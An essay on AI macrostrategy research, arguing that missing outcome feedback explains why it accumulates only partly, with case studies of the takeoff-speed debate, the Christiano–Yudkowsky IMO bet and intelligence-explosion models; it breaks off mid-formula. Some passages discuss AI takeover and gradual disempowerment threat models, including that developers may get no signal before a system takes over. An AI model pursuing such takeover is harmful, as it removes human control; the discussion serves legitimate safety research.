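# Missing feedback as an explanation for why AI macrostrategy research does not accumulate

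## What are AI macrostrategy, feedback and cumulative research?

AI macrostrategy is research on which high-level priorities and choices would make the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) go well. People in neighbouring fields mostly take a priority as given. For example, an engineer tries to make an AI system follow instructions, and a policy analyst drafts a rule for licensing such systems. A macrostrategy researcher asks which of these jobs deserves more people and money, or whether some other job matters more. Macrostrategy researchers also ask how quickly takeoff would happen, meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and whether it would be safer for the leading AI developer to be years or only months ahead of its nearest rival. Another question is whether people who care about the distant future should focus on preventing catastrophes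 or on improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens.

Critics complain that AI macrostrategy research does not accumulate. They say that people discuss each paper or post, but the next author starts more or less afresh. One explanation is missing feedback, since the events that would show who was right are years away or may never happen. Both the complaint and the explanation use terms that are easy to use loosely, such as "cumulative" and "feedback".

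### Where the field came from and who works in it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), a researcher there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the word "macrostrategy" emerged only in the institute's later years, although the idea underpinned its work throughout. He wrote this history in the year the institute closed. Bostrom defines the field as the study of how present-day actions may connect to long-term outcomes for humanity. The staff began with the ethics of human enhancement. AI moved to the centre after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) outgrew the book and became *Superintelligence* (2014).

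Much of the institute's macrostrategy research was a search for "crucial considerations", arguments or facts that would overturn a high-level priority if people took them into account. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates the idea with a hiker who fine-tunes a route by compass and then notices that the magnet has come loose. The hiker no longer has a reason to trust any of the earlier readings.

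*Macrostrategy research*, a May 2026 review by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, describes a loosely connected set of efforts with no agreed name. Its clearest example of a group devoted to AI macrostrategy is Forethought, a small research organisation. MATS's *Forethought*, a page for people seeking mentorship from the group, lists takeoff speeds, concentration of power, deals with AI systems and the governance of space among the group's topics. The AI Futures Project writes scenarios of how very capable AI might arrive, ACS Research works on the gradual disempowerment of humans, and a number of grantmakers and think tanks do some macrostrategy alongside their main work.

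Very few people work on AI macrostrategy. 80,000 Hours says "probably only dozens" do dedicated, AI-relevant macrostrategy, but this is a guess from an organisation that wants more people to enter the field. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an older, undated forum post written some time after the US CHIPS Act of 2022, gives a lower guess for a narrower category. It distinguishes estimates of single parameters (when advanced AI arrives, how fast takeoff goes, how hard AI is to align with human intentions) from holistic models that combine such estimates into advice. It estimates that fewer than 20 people worked primarily on holistic models, while hundreds worked on alignment in some capacity.

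### Four kinds of claim

A single piece of strategic advice usually contains several claims that have to be checked against different evidence. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom asked whether the world should want faster or slower progress in computer hardware, and guessed slower. Faster computers would probably bring AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. They might also let people build AI by brute force, without much understanding of what they were doing.

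A *descriptive* claim is about what is or will be the case, for instance the year in which AI reaches some level of ability. A *causal* claim is about what an action or change will bring about, for instance that cheap computing power lowers the skill needed to build AI. A *sign* claim is about whether more of something helps or harms on the whole, for instance that slower hardware progress is better. Bostrom took the word "sign" from arithmetic, where it means plus or minus, and set aside how much anybody could do about the quantity. A *value* claim is about what counts as better in the first place. Bostrom's value claim was a rule of thumb, to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe.

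The sign claim depends on all the others, so a change in one descriptive claim can turn it from negative to positive. Bostrom conceded, for example, that someone who expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity soon might want AI as early as possible. He also walked his audience through seven steps of reasoning about whether to fund nanotechnology, each of which reversed the conclusion of the step before: fund it for its benefits, don't fund it because of the weapons, fund it because irresponsible people will otherwise develop it first, and so on. He saw no reason to think that the seventh step was the last. Most of the reversals came from further arguments, and hardly any came from observations.

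Events can test some of the four kinds of claim more easily than others. A descriptive claim can be settled by waiting until the date it names. Testing a causal claim also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and testing a sign claim requires adding up all the effects, including distant ones. No event settles a value claim. People who say that macrostrategy "cannot be tested" are often thinking of sign and value claims, while those who say it can are often thinking of forecasts.

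### What counts as feedback

Feedback here means information that shows whether an earlier claim was right and that reaches people who can revise the claim. Nobody learns from a failed prediction unless someone compares it with what happened.

*Outcome feedback* comes from seeing what happened after a claim was made. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists whose methods for checking forecasts also apply to other subjects, compares a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until its result is known. Big-picture claims can sometimes be checked this way. 80,000 Hours recalls Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned of imminent global famine. Governments acted on such fears, and many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for water, ration cards and medical care. The outcome showed that the fears were wildly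 overblown, but only after these policies had done harm.

Criticism works differently because it doesn't depend on an event. One person finds a gap in another's argument, and the other may revise it. In a small example, a commenter on *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* objected that the post seemed to assume a very fast takeoff. The author replied that takeoff would probably last a year or two, but later, "after further reflection", replaced that answer with a median of about three and a half years and a 90% interval from six months to fifteen years. The new estimate covered a wider range and may well have been an improvement, but it came only from more thought, since no takeoff had occurred to test it against.

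Proof and replication are the other two ways a field can correct itself. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. That is enough in mathematics, but disputes in strategy are usually about the premises. Replication means running a study again to see whether it gives the same result. *From Papers to Progress* (Cusati and Brown, 2026) cites efforts in which 39 of 100 psychology experiments and 22 of 67 economics results replicated. Arguments about the first arrival of superhuman AI can't be tested this way because there is no study to repeat.

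So "missing feedback" in macrostrategy should mean missing outcome feedback. Criticism is available to at least some researchers, although 80,000 Hours warns independent researchers that they will lack the kind of feedback a think tank gives its staff. But *Work on macrostrategy research to help shape humanity's future* (Qureshi, 2026), a summary of the same review, lists among the career's drawbacks that researchers often cannot verify their conclusions against reality.

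In 2014, Bostrom asked why crucial considerations often arise for people who try to benefit the whole future but rarely for people who want a healthy family and a decent career. He suggested that one reason might be that billions of people have pursued ordinary goals and "received a lot of feedback". He also offered three other possible explanations, including that the goal of benefiting the whole future is hard to define.

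Outcome feedback can also be useless. *When feedback is ignored* (Jacoby, Mazursky and colleagues, 1984) distinguishes it from *cognitive feedback*, which explains why an answer was accurate or not. In the study, 17 security analysts did a realistic task with real stock data, and the better performers were more likely to ignore outcome feedback that neither explained nor predicted anything. The sample is small, but the distinction is useful because a researcher who learns only that an answer was wrong does not know which premise to change.

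### What counts as cumulative research

FORRT's *Cumulative science*, a glossary entry, defines the term as the pursuit of "a cumulative base of knowledge" on which a science may build. This definition is circular and gives an outsider nothing to look for. Three signs are easier to observe. Researchers retire failed claims, meaning they stop relying on them and say so. Estimates narrow, meaning informed people defend a smaller range of answers. Later work uses earlier results as premises or tools instead of arguing the matter again from the start.

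Research can show one mark of accumulation, reuse of earlier work, without another, convergence on agreement. Petrovich (2018), in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas. The Case of Analytic Philosophy*, classified each citation in 60 papers from leading philosophy journals between 1950 and 2009 by its role in the argument. He concluded that analytic philosophy had begun to accumulate after the Second World War, but without the rise in consensus expected of a science. He suggests that this is because the discipline broke up into sub-fields. Whether analytic philosophy counts as cumulative therefore depends on whether one looks at reuse or convergence.

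Citations are the obvious way to measure reuse, but they are imperfect. Petrovich reports an older study of 30 theoretical physics articles in which 41% of the citations were perfunctory. Citation counts can also understate reuse, because researchers may stop citing an idea once everybody has absorbed it. In 1970 the historian of science Derek Price tried to measure how cumulative a field is by the age of the work it cites. *Science and its significant other* (2017) recounts that he saw a "research front" in the hard sciences, where scholars work on their colleagues' latest findings, but could find none in the humanities.

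Accumulation is also not the same as truth, as Petrovich insists. A field can narrow its estimates because the evidence has come in, or because everyone has read the same influential report. Data is not enough to produce accumulation either. Software engineering researchers can run experiments, but Cusati and Brown, drawing on a survey of 280 of them, describe a literature in which later papers qualify or contradict a claim while the original stands unchanged and nobody keeps track. The respondents chose to take part, and Cusati and Brown grant that the survey does not prove their diagnosis. Still, it is a reason not to assume that better feedback alone would make a field's research accumulate.

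### Predictions that resolve, and how to score them

Outcome feedback requires a claim that an outcome could contradict. A *resolvable prediction* is a statement with a date and criteria that let a third party judge whether it came true. "Governments will get serious about AI" does not qualify. "By 31 December 2028 at least one G7 country will have a law in force that requires a licence to train the largest AI models" would qualify if someone defined "largest".

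Most such predictions carry a probability, so a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the prediction was. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance may still have been right to do so if it doesn't happen. The meteorologists' working group therefore recommends checking forecasts in sets. For the same reason, a *track record*, a complete public list of someone's predictions and their outcomes, is more informative than a famous hit or miss.

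A set of forecasts can be judged on two qualities, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. *Discrimination* is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. It is also common for forecasts to discriminate between events but be poorly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, examined 85 rain forecasts and found that rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but that it rained only half the time when the stated probability was 80% to 100%.

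Brier's paper also introduced the score that now bears his name, which rewards both qualities at once. In its usual modern form it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over *n* questions:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a natural baseline. The last column of the table gives the average score over many events that each have a true 70% chance of happening.

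| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest 70% does best, and a forecaster who inflates it to 90% does no better than one who shrugs and says 50%. This holds in general. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which vanishes when *p* equals *q*. Brier designed the score for exactly this purpose, so that forecasters could gain nothing by saying something other than what they believed. (His original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2. Its values are double those given here, a common source of confusion when people compare scores.)

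The score is less useful for studying catastrophes because the rarer an event is, the easier it is to score well without skill. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%. In every year without a disaster, the first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.01. Both scores look excellent and they differ by less than 0.01, even though the forecasters' tenfold disagreement could decide where a great deal of money goes.

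The causal thesis is that AI macrostrategy research fails to accumulate because researchers seldom learn from later events whether their claims were right, and so have little reason to abandon those claims, narrow their estimates or build on one result rather than another.

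## Has work on AI macrostrategy failed to accumulate?

Work on AI macrostrategy has only partly failed to accumulate. Researchers do reuse earlier work, and in the best-documented debate they have moved from trading analogies to arguing about measurable quantities. However, they have abandoned few claims outright. Some estimates have narrowed, but it is hard to tell whether people changed their minds or different people joined the debate and used different definitions. The evidence that the field fails to accumulate is mostly the opinion of people who work in it or fund it, and much of it concerns whether anyone still finds big new ideas, which is a slightly different question.

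### Major insights since 2015

In 2020 Max Daniel, a macrostrategy researcher, asked his colleagues whether the field had produced any major new insights since 2015. He counted only original ideas, not the spread of older ones. His examples of major insights all came from before 2015. One was that human activity is a greater extinction risk than nature. Another was that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that by default its effects might fall well short of the best possible.

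Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing future suffering, answered that nothing since 2015 met this bar. He still thought the field had made significant progress, mostly by refining and spreading existing ideas. In 2015, he said, many people shared one picture of advanced AI, which he associated with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. By 2020 people disagreed about takeoff speeds, whether an advanced AI would behave like a single agent, and whether getting AI to share human goals might take little effort. Baumann considered this change major, but many of the criticisms behind it predated 2015.

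Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, objected that the phrase "major insights" seemed to imply that only arguments that overturn a big-picture view count as progress. She thought such arguments came early because the questions were new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Since 2015 she had seen good analysis of AI timelines, takeoff speeds and scenarios with many competing AI systems. None of it gave definitive answers, but she found it useful for deciding where grants should go. Daniel came to doubt his standard for a major insight, because supposedly new ideas in any field usually have precursors. He still treated the shortage of such insights as mild evidence against the value of the research, and he argued for a more academic division of labour.

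Daniel's question was about novelty, and a field can accumulate without much of it. Cumulative research mostly consists of refining old ideas and passing them on, so Baumann's answer is, if anything, evidence that macrostrategy accumulates. Lost refinements would be stronger evidence for the complaint, and the 2020 discussion included an example. Several people tried to work out who had first made a particular argument for "patient philanthropy", the idea that altruists should invest their money now and give it away later. One remembered a conversation at a weekend retreat in about 2014, and another remembered private correspondence between 2008 and 2012. A researcher who had recently developed the argument asked them to publish any other old insights, so that people who hadn't been there would not have to rediscover them.

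In another exchange, somebody suggested to Daniel that the field had learned that nanotechnology was not a major existential risk. Daniel wasn't sure anyone had learned this. People might have stopped worrying about nanotechnology because of new arguments, or just because they became more interested in AI. If people drop a claim without saying why, a newcomer can't know whether it is safe to ignore.

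A later reviewer of *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection of academic papers about influencing the far future, made a complaint similar to Daniel's. The reviewer imagined advising the head of a large organisation who wanted to know what to do differently, and found surprisingly little to pass on. The reviewer offered three explanations: such books may exist mainly to make the subject respectable in universities, new ideas may appear first in blog posts and working papers that books then reprint, or ideas may be getting harder to find. The reviewer preferred the first explanation and called a single book weak evidence for the third. One commenter believed ideas had become harder to find since about 2017, but said the book had barely affected this view, because very few arguments are important, plausible and new while also meeting academic standards.

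The review is also a poor measure of progress because the reviewer set aside many of the essays for starting from different assumptions, such as population models that leave out digital minds and space settlement. This makes sense when advising a funder who shares the reviewer's assumptions, but it means that an essay challenging those assumptions could count as irrelevant even if the challenge is right.

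### A forecast that the findable ideas were nearly exhausted

In 2019 three researchers at Convergence, a small organisation that studies existential risk, argued for more strategy research. They expected progress to be slow at first, because nobody has yet identified the central questions, then fast, because each good answer suggests several new questions, and then slow again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. They placed the field near the beginning of this S-curve.

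One reader suspected that it was nearer the end, and thought that many crucial considerations remained but that researchers had almost exhausted the ones they could reliably find by this kind of work. The reader also pointed out that the two sides made different predictions, and that Convergence could disprove the pessimistic one by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years.

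Three topics that have since become prominent could count against the pessimist. The first is gradual disempowerment, the worry that humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any AI seizing power. The second is AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The third is what people should prepare for, besides uncontrolled AI, if AI compresses decades of technological change into a few years. All three could change what a funder supports, so the pessimist seems to have underestimated what was still to come.

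But none of the three was new in Daniel's sense. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a gradual loss of control in early 2019. Bostrom discussed the mistreatment of digital minds in *Superintelligence*, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965. Someone who counts only ideas without precursors could therefore still defend the forecast. The forecast didn't define "valuable" or give an exact date, so the later work can't settle whether it was right.

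### What citation studies measure

Citation data could replace some of these impressions. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) analysed AI safety publications and found a significant increase in research since 2015, along with a severe lack of research into concrete policies. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, also reports growth in publications since 2016. However, both cover AI safety, which is much broader and more technical than macrostrategy, and a growing number of papers does not show that later papers build on earlier ones.

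A more useful study would classify macrostrategy citations by role, as Petrovich did for analytic philosophy. It would still miss a good deal, because macrostrategy researchers publish many of their arguments as forum posts and comments, which often lack formal citations. It would also miss discussion in private documents. One participant in the 2019 discussion had heard that people at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI conducted a fair amount of AI strategy discussion that way.

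Another way to check is to follow one debate and look for the three signs of accumulation: retired claims, narrower estimates and reuse. The debate over takeoff speed is a favourable case because it is old and mostly public, and has identifiable sides. Even if research accumulates here, it may not on less popular questions.

### Takeoff speed from 2008 to 2023

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on the exchange, lists a live debate in June 2011 and another post by Hanson in 2014. Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected a process lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

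The disagreement affects what people should do now. In a gradual takeoff, governments and researchers would first see alarming but survivable AI systems and could learn from them. In a sudden takeoff, any safety method would have to be ready beforehand, and nobody could have tested it on a comparable system.

In 2018 Christiano made the disagreement more precise by defining takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output currently doubles about every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than any global growth in modern history.

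AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Christiano's definition to estimates of world output through history, checking whether each doubling had followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. A cumulative field should show this kind of reuse.

The other side took much longer to respond. In the discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, someone speaking for Yudkowsky's institute said that its members still disagreed with Christiano but had other priorities, and that their view had many parts to explain. Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in detail in September 2021, about three and a half years after it appeared. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because regulation would keep useful AI systems out of the economy. In that case, no four-year doubling would ever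 occur. Other critics rejected the measure because humans could lose the ability to change course before growth accelerated.

Much of the 2021 debate restated older arguments. Yudkowsky compared advanced AI to the first nuclear bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the evolution of humans from apes, all cases in which a threshold seemed to matter more than steady improvement. Christiano preferred comparisons with economic history, chess programs and ships. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this "reference class tennis", because there are enough possible comparisons to support any answer. Yudkowsky had listed most of these analogies in a 2013 paper and concluded that they contradicted each other, but he and Christiano were still using them in 2021.

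Some of the arguments changed readers' minds, but in different directions. Christiano argued that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for designing technology, so the jump from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence about AI systems that companies deliberately make more useful. One reader gave this as the main reason they came to think a gradual takeoff more likely. Another reader of the same essay came to think it less likely, because they had expected Christiano's case to be stronger. Neither reader could check their new opinion against an actual takeoff, since none had happened.

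The clearest candidate for a retired claim is Hanson's expectation that the first human-level AIs would be uploads, or detailed computer copies of human brains. Machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes this route look less likely. Outcome feedback had some effect here, but I hesitate to say that the field retired the claim. The debate mostly moved on to Christiano's defense of gradual takeoff, which doesn't rely on uploads.

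Estimates of speed seem to have narrowed too. In a 2023 report published by Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. He considered "slow takeoff" a misnomer for such a scenario, since progress can be continuous and still very fast.

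Three years is much shorter than the decades Hanson had in mind, but Davidson measured from 20% automation, while Hanson was describing a whole industrial transformation. The leading advocates of gradual takeoff had also changed. So although the range of commonly defended views narrowed, this doesn't show that anyone who had expected decades now expected three years.

### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

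Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one question to forecast that would resolve within a few years. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which the world's best school students attempt six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his rule was usually problem 6.

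Christiano also worked out beforehand how much the result should count. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. He added that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. This was unusually good practice, because readers could see which beliefs the outcome was supposed to change.

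In July 2025 OpenAI announced that three former medallists had graded an experimental model's proofs and that it had scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model reached the same score. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, so the results did not count against Christiano's separate 4% forecast. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the associated prediction market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

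Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but neither was good. Christiano's 8% has a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% has one of 0.71, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. One question is too little to rank two forecasters, as Christiano acknowledged when he wished for a larger set of bets. It is perhaps more informative that both were wrong, because both had been confident that AI would not progress this fast in mathematics.

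The result was also weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had warned that he was mainly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. They had looked for disagreements closer to the main question but found none they could bet on. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling in a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the world ended.

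Even the planned update became harder to interpret. Christiano had said a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than smooth scaling of machine learning does. But OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose training methods and to letting the model use more computing power while it worked, which a believer in smooth scaling could reasonably claim as a success. In the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter said the result was obviously coming and should not change the mind of anyone paying attention. Another replied that a prediction market had put the chance at only about 40% before the announcement.

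A commenter on Christiano's original post admitted losing track of which models of AI progress had led to the disagreement. The forecast had resolved and people knew who had come closer, but they were less sure which part of either theory to revise.

### The software intelligence explosion

Since 2025 much of the debate has been about a narrower mechanism, a *software intelligence explosion*. AI systems would take over AI research and write better AI software, which would do still better research, all without needing more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the tendency for each improvement to be harder to find than the last.

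Researchers express the balance between these forces as *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a simple model, software quality is Rʳ, where R is cumulative effort. If AI does all the research, and better software means proportionally more research per year, then R grows each year by an amount proportional to Rʳ. Its percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to Rʳ/R, or Rʳ⁻¹. This rate rises as research accumulates if *r* is above 1, so progress accelerates, but it falls if *r* is below 1, and the explosion doesn't last.

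Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asked what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself, and described this as an open problem. Newer work treats these returns as a parameter that people can try to estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models stylised.

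The main objection concerns computing power, or compute. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Economists model this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, where L is research labour, C is compute and Y is the pace of progress:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

I give the two inputs equal weight here and set today's values of L and C to 1. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both are necessary, and even unlimited labour can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this ceiling is 32, close to the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. For ρ = −0.5 it is only 4, and for ρ = −0.1 it is 1,024. A modest disagreement about ρ therefore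 leads to a very large disagreement about how much progress could speed up. The same article quotes the research organisation Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute from data on AI laboratories, but two models of the same data gave opposite answers. Labour could substitute well enough to avoid a bottleneck in one model, but not in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. The 2026 paper on automating AI research describes the evidence on this point as mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments need to grow in this way. Researchers have therefore narrowed the question considerably but have not yet answered it.

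Macrostrategy researchers have also found smaller questions that they could investigate before any AI takeoff. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a key question, whose answer would change at least one side's view, is whether algorithmic improvements that work in small models also work in large ones. If the most important improvements show their value only at large scale, AI researchers would need a lot of compute to discover them. Laboratories can test this by trying the same improvement in models of several sizes, whereas the analogies to apes and aeroplanes could never be tested this way.

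Criticism has also changed at least one estimate. Davidson wrote the Forethought article on compute bottlenecks, and a commenter replied that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research had changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple model and said that anyone using that model should choose a ρ above −0.2, which implies a higher ceiling. He was less sure that the objection applied to a model in which experiments must grow with the largest AI systems.

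According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the threshold for an explosion by September 2026, but newer systems were probably approaching it.

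## Why are strategic claims about AI so rarely tested?

Strategic claims about AI are rarely tested because most of what people observe is about as likely on one view as on its rival. The few events that would settle a dispute may be decades away, or may leave nobody able to learn from them. Neel Nanda's *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025) describes how this affects people's judgment.

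Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how AI models arrive at their answers. Audiences at his talks ask whether this research will make AI safe, and he thinks they take his replies far too seriously. An interpretability researcher can check many ideas by experiment, but a strategist has to extrapolate from past trends and reason from analogies, and may not be able to tell a sound argument from nonsense. Nanda thinks some researchers do well because they get plenty of feedback. When they turn to strategy, he says, they form bad opinions and "just never correct them", because no evidence is ever strong enough to change their minds. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein also listed the chance to learn from feedback as a condition for trusting an expert's intuition.

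Strategic mistakes can spread because listeners treat a good research record as proof of good strategic judgment. Nanda advises people to study many views and combine them. This helps against one person's blind spots, but not against an error the whole group shares.

Nanda argues from experience rather than data, and he may overstate the contrast. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, believes that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress. He wrote this in the discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on how safety researchers helped speed up AI. If Marks is right, people who run experiments can still fool themselves, though they have more chances to notice than strategists do.

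### Six obstacles

The outcome that would test a strategic claim may arrive late, or only after the decisive event. Marks hopes that developers can make each generation of AI safe with help from the generation before. His plan works as long as no generation takes over and each one is useful for making the next one safe. Ngo objects that developers have no reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so they can keep believing in the plan until the takeover happens. Until then, the record could look the same whether or not the plan was going to work.

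Testing a claim about what an action achieved means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. He has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Ngo doubts this, citing an OpenAI experiment in which raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than 100 times its size trained without it. Beth Barnes replied that the small model had probably become too closely fitted to those raters, and Ngo accepted that its real advantage could be much smaller. Further experiments could settle how much RLHF improves a model, but they can't show how investors would have responded to a different ChatGPT in 2022.

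Missing feedback also distorts who gets credit. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Jan Kulveit of ACS Research recalls that in early 2023 his group talked about several easy ways to make language models more capable, and wrote nothing about them for that reason. He says the group got roughly no credit for this, because nobody can see the steps it didn't take.

Important terms often have no agreed test. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, which leaves a lot of room for argument. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton,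 agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defines intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

A forecast that avoids such narrow definitions, by contrast, has no clear date on which it fails. OpenAI now describes AGI as a continuous process rather than a single breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. This may better describe how AI develops, but it makes "AGI by 2030" harder to score.

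Whichever way a one-off event turns out, the outcome barely contradicts a probability assigned to it. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their forecasting skill, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. If humanity survives, the experts will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

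People may also heed a warning and so prevent what it predicted. Marks thinks current AI systems could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't because they refrain, with some help from safeguards. Someone who warned of destructive AI ten years ago could say that developers listened, while a sceptic could say that the danger was never there. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.

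Climate scientists can estimate what would happen if nobody tried to reduce emissions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no comparable baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them.

Predictions can also make themselves come true. Some safety researchers justified work on chatbots by saying that someone else would build them anyway. But Ngo observes that this "someone else" was mainly other safety researchers using the same justification.

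Finally, people can keep a theory after its forecast fails, because the forecast also depended on other assumptions and they can give up one of those instead. Ngo recalls a 2019 talk at DeepMind in which the safety researcher Jan Leike argued that AGI was about six years away. Leike and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, believed that AI would keep improving as developers scaled it up. Ngo thinks they were right that progress would be faster than almost anyone expected, but wrong to expect AGI by now. The missed date could mean that scale isn't enough, or only that they misjudged how quickly companies would scale.

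The table shows which obstacles affect the four kinds of strategic claim.

| Obstacle | Descriptive claim | Causal claim | Sign claim | Value claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late outcome | If its date is distant | If the effect is distant | Nearly always, since distant effects count | No |
| Missing comparison | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No agreed test for a term | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for words like "better" |
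| Probability of a one-off event | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warning changes the outcome | Yes | Yes, if people avoid the action | Yes, if people avoid the action | No |
| Side assumptions | Yes | Yes | Yes, more than for any other kind | No |

Most of the obstacles to testing don't apply to value claims, but only because no event can settle a value claim. Sign claims are the hardest to test, and they are also the ones funders and governments most want settled.

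### How slowly weak evidence adds up

These obstacles usually leave some evidence, but not much. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two views. Each independent observation multiplies the odds by a factor *k*, which is how much more likely the observation is on one view than on the other. After *n* observations that all favour the same view, the odds are

odds = kⁿ

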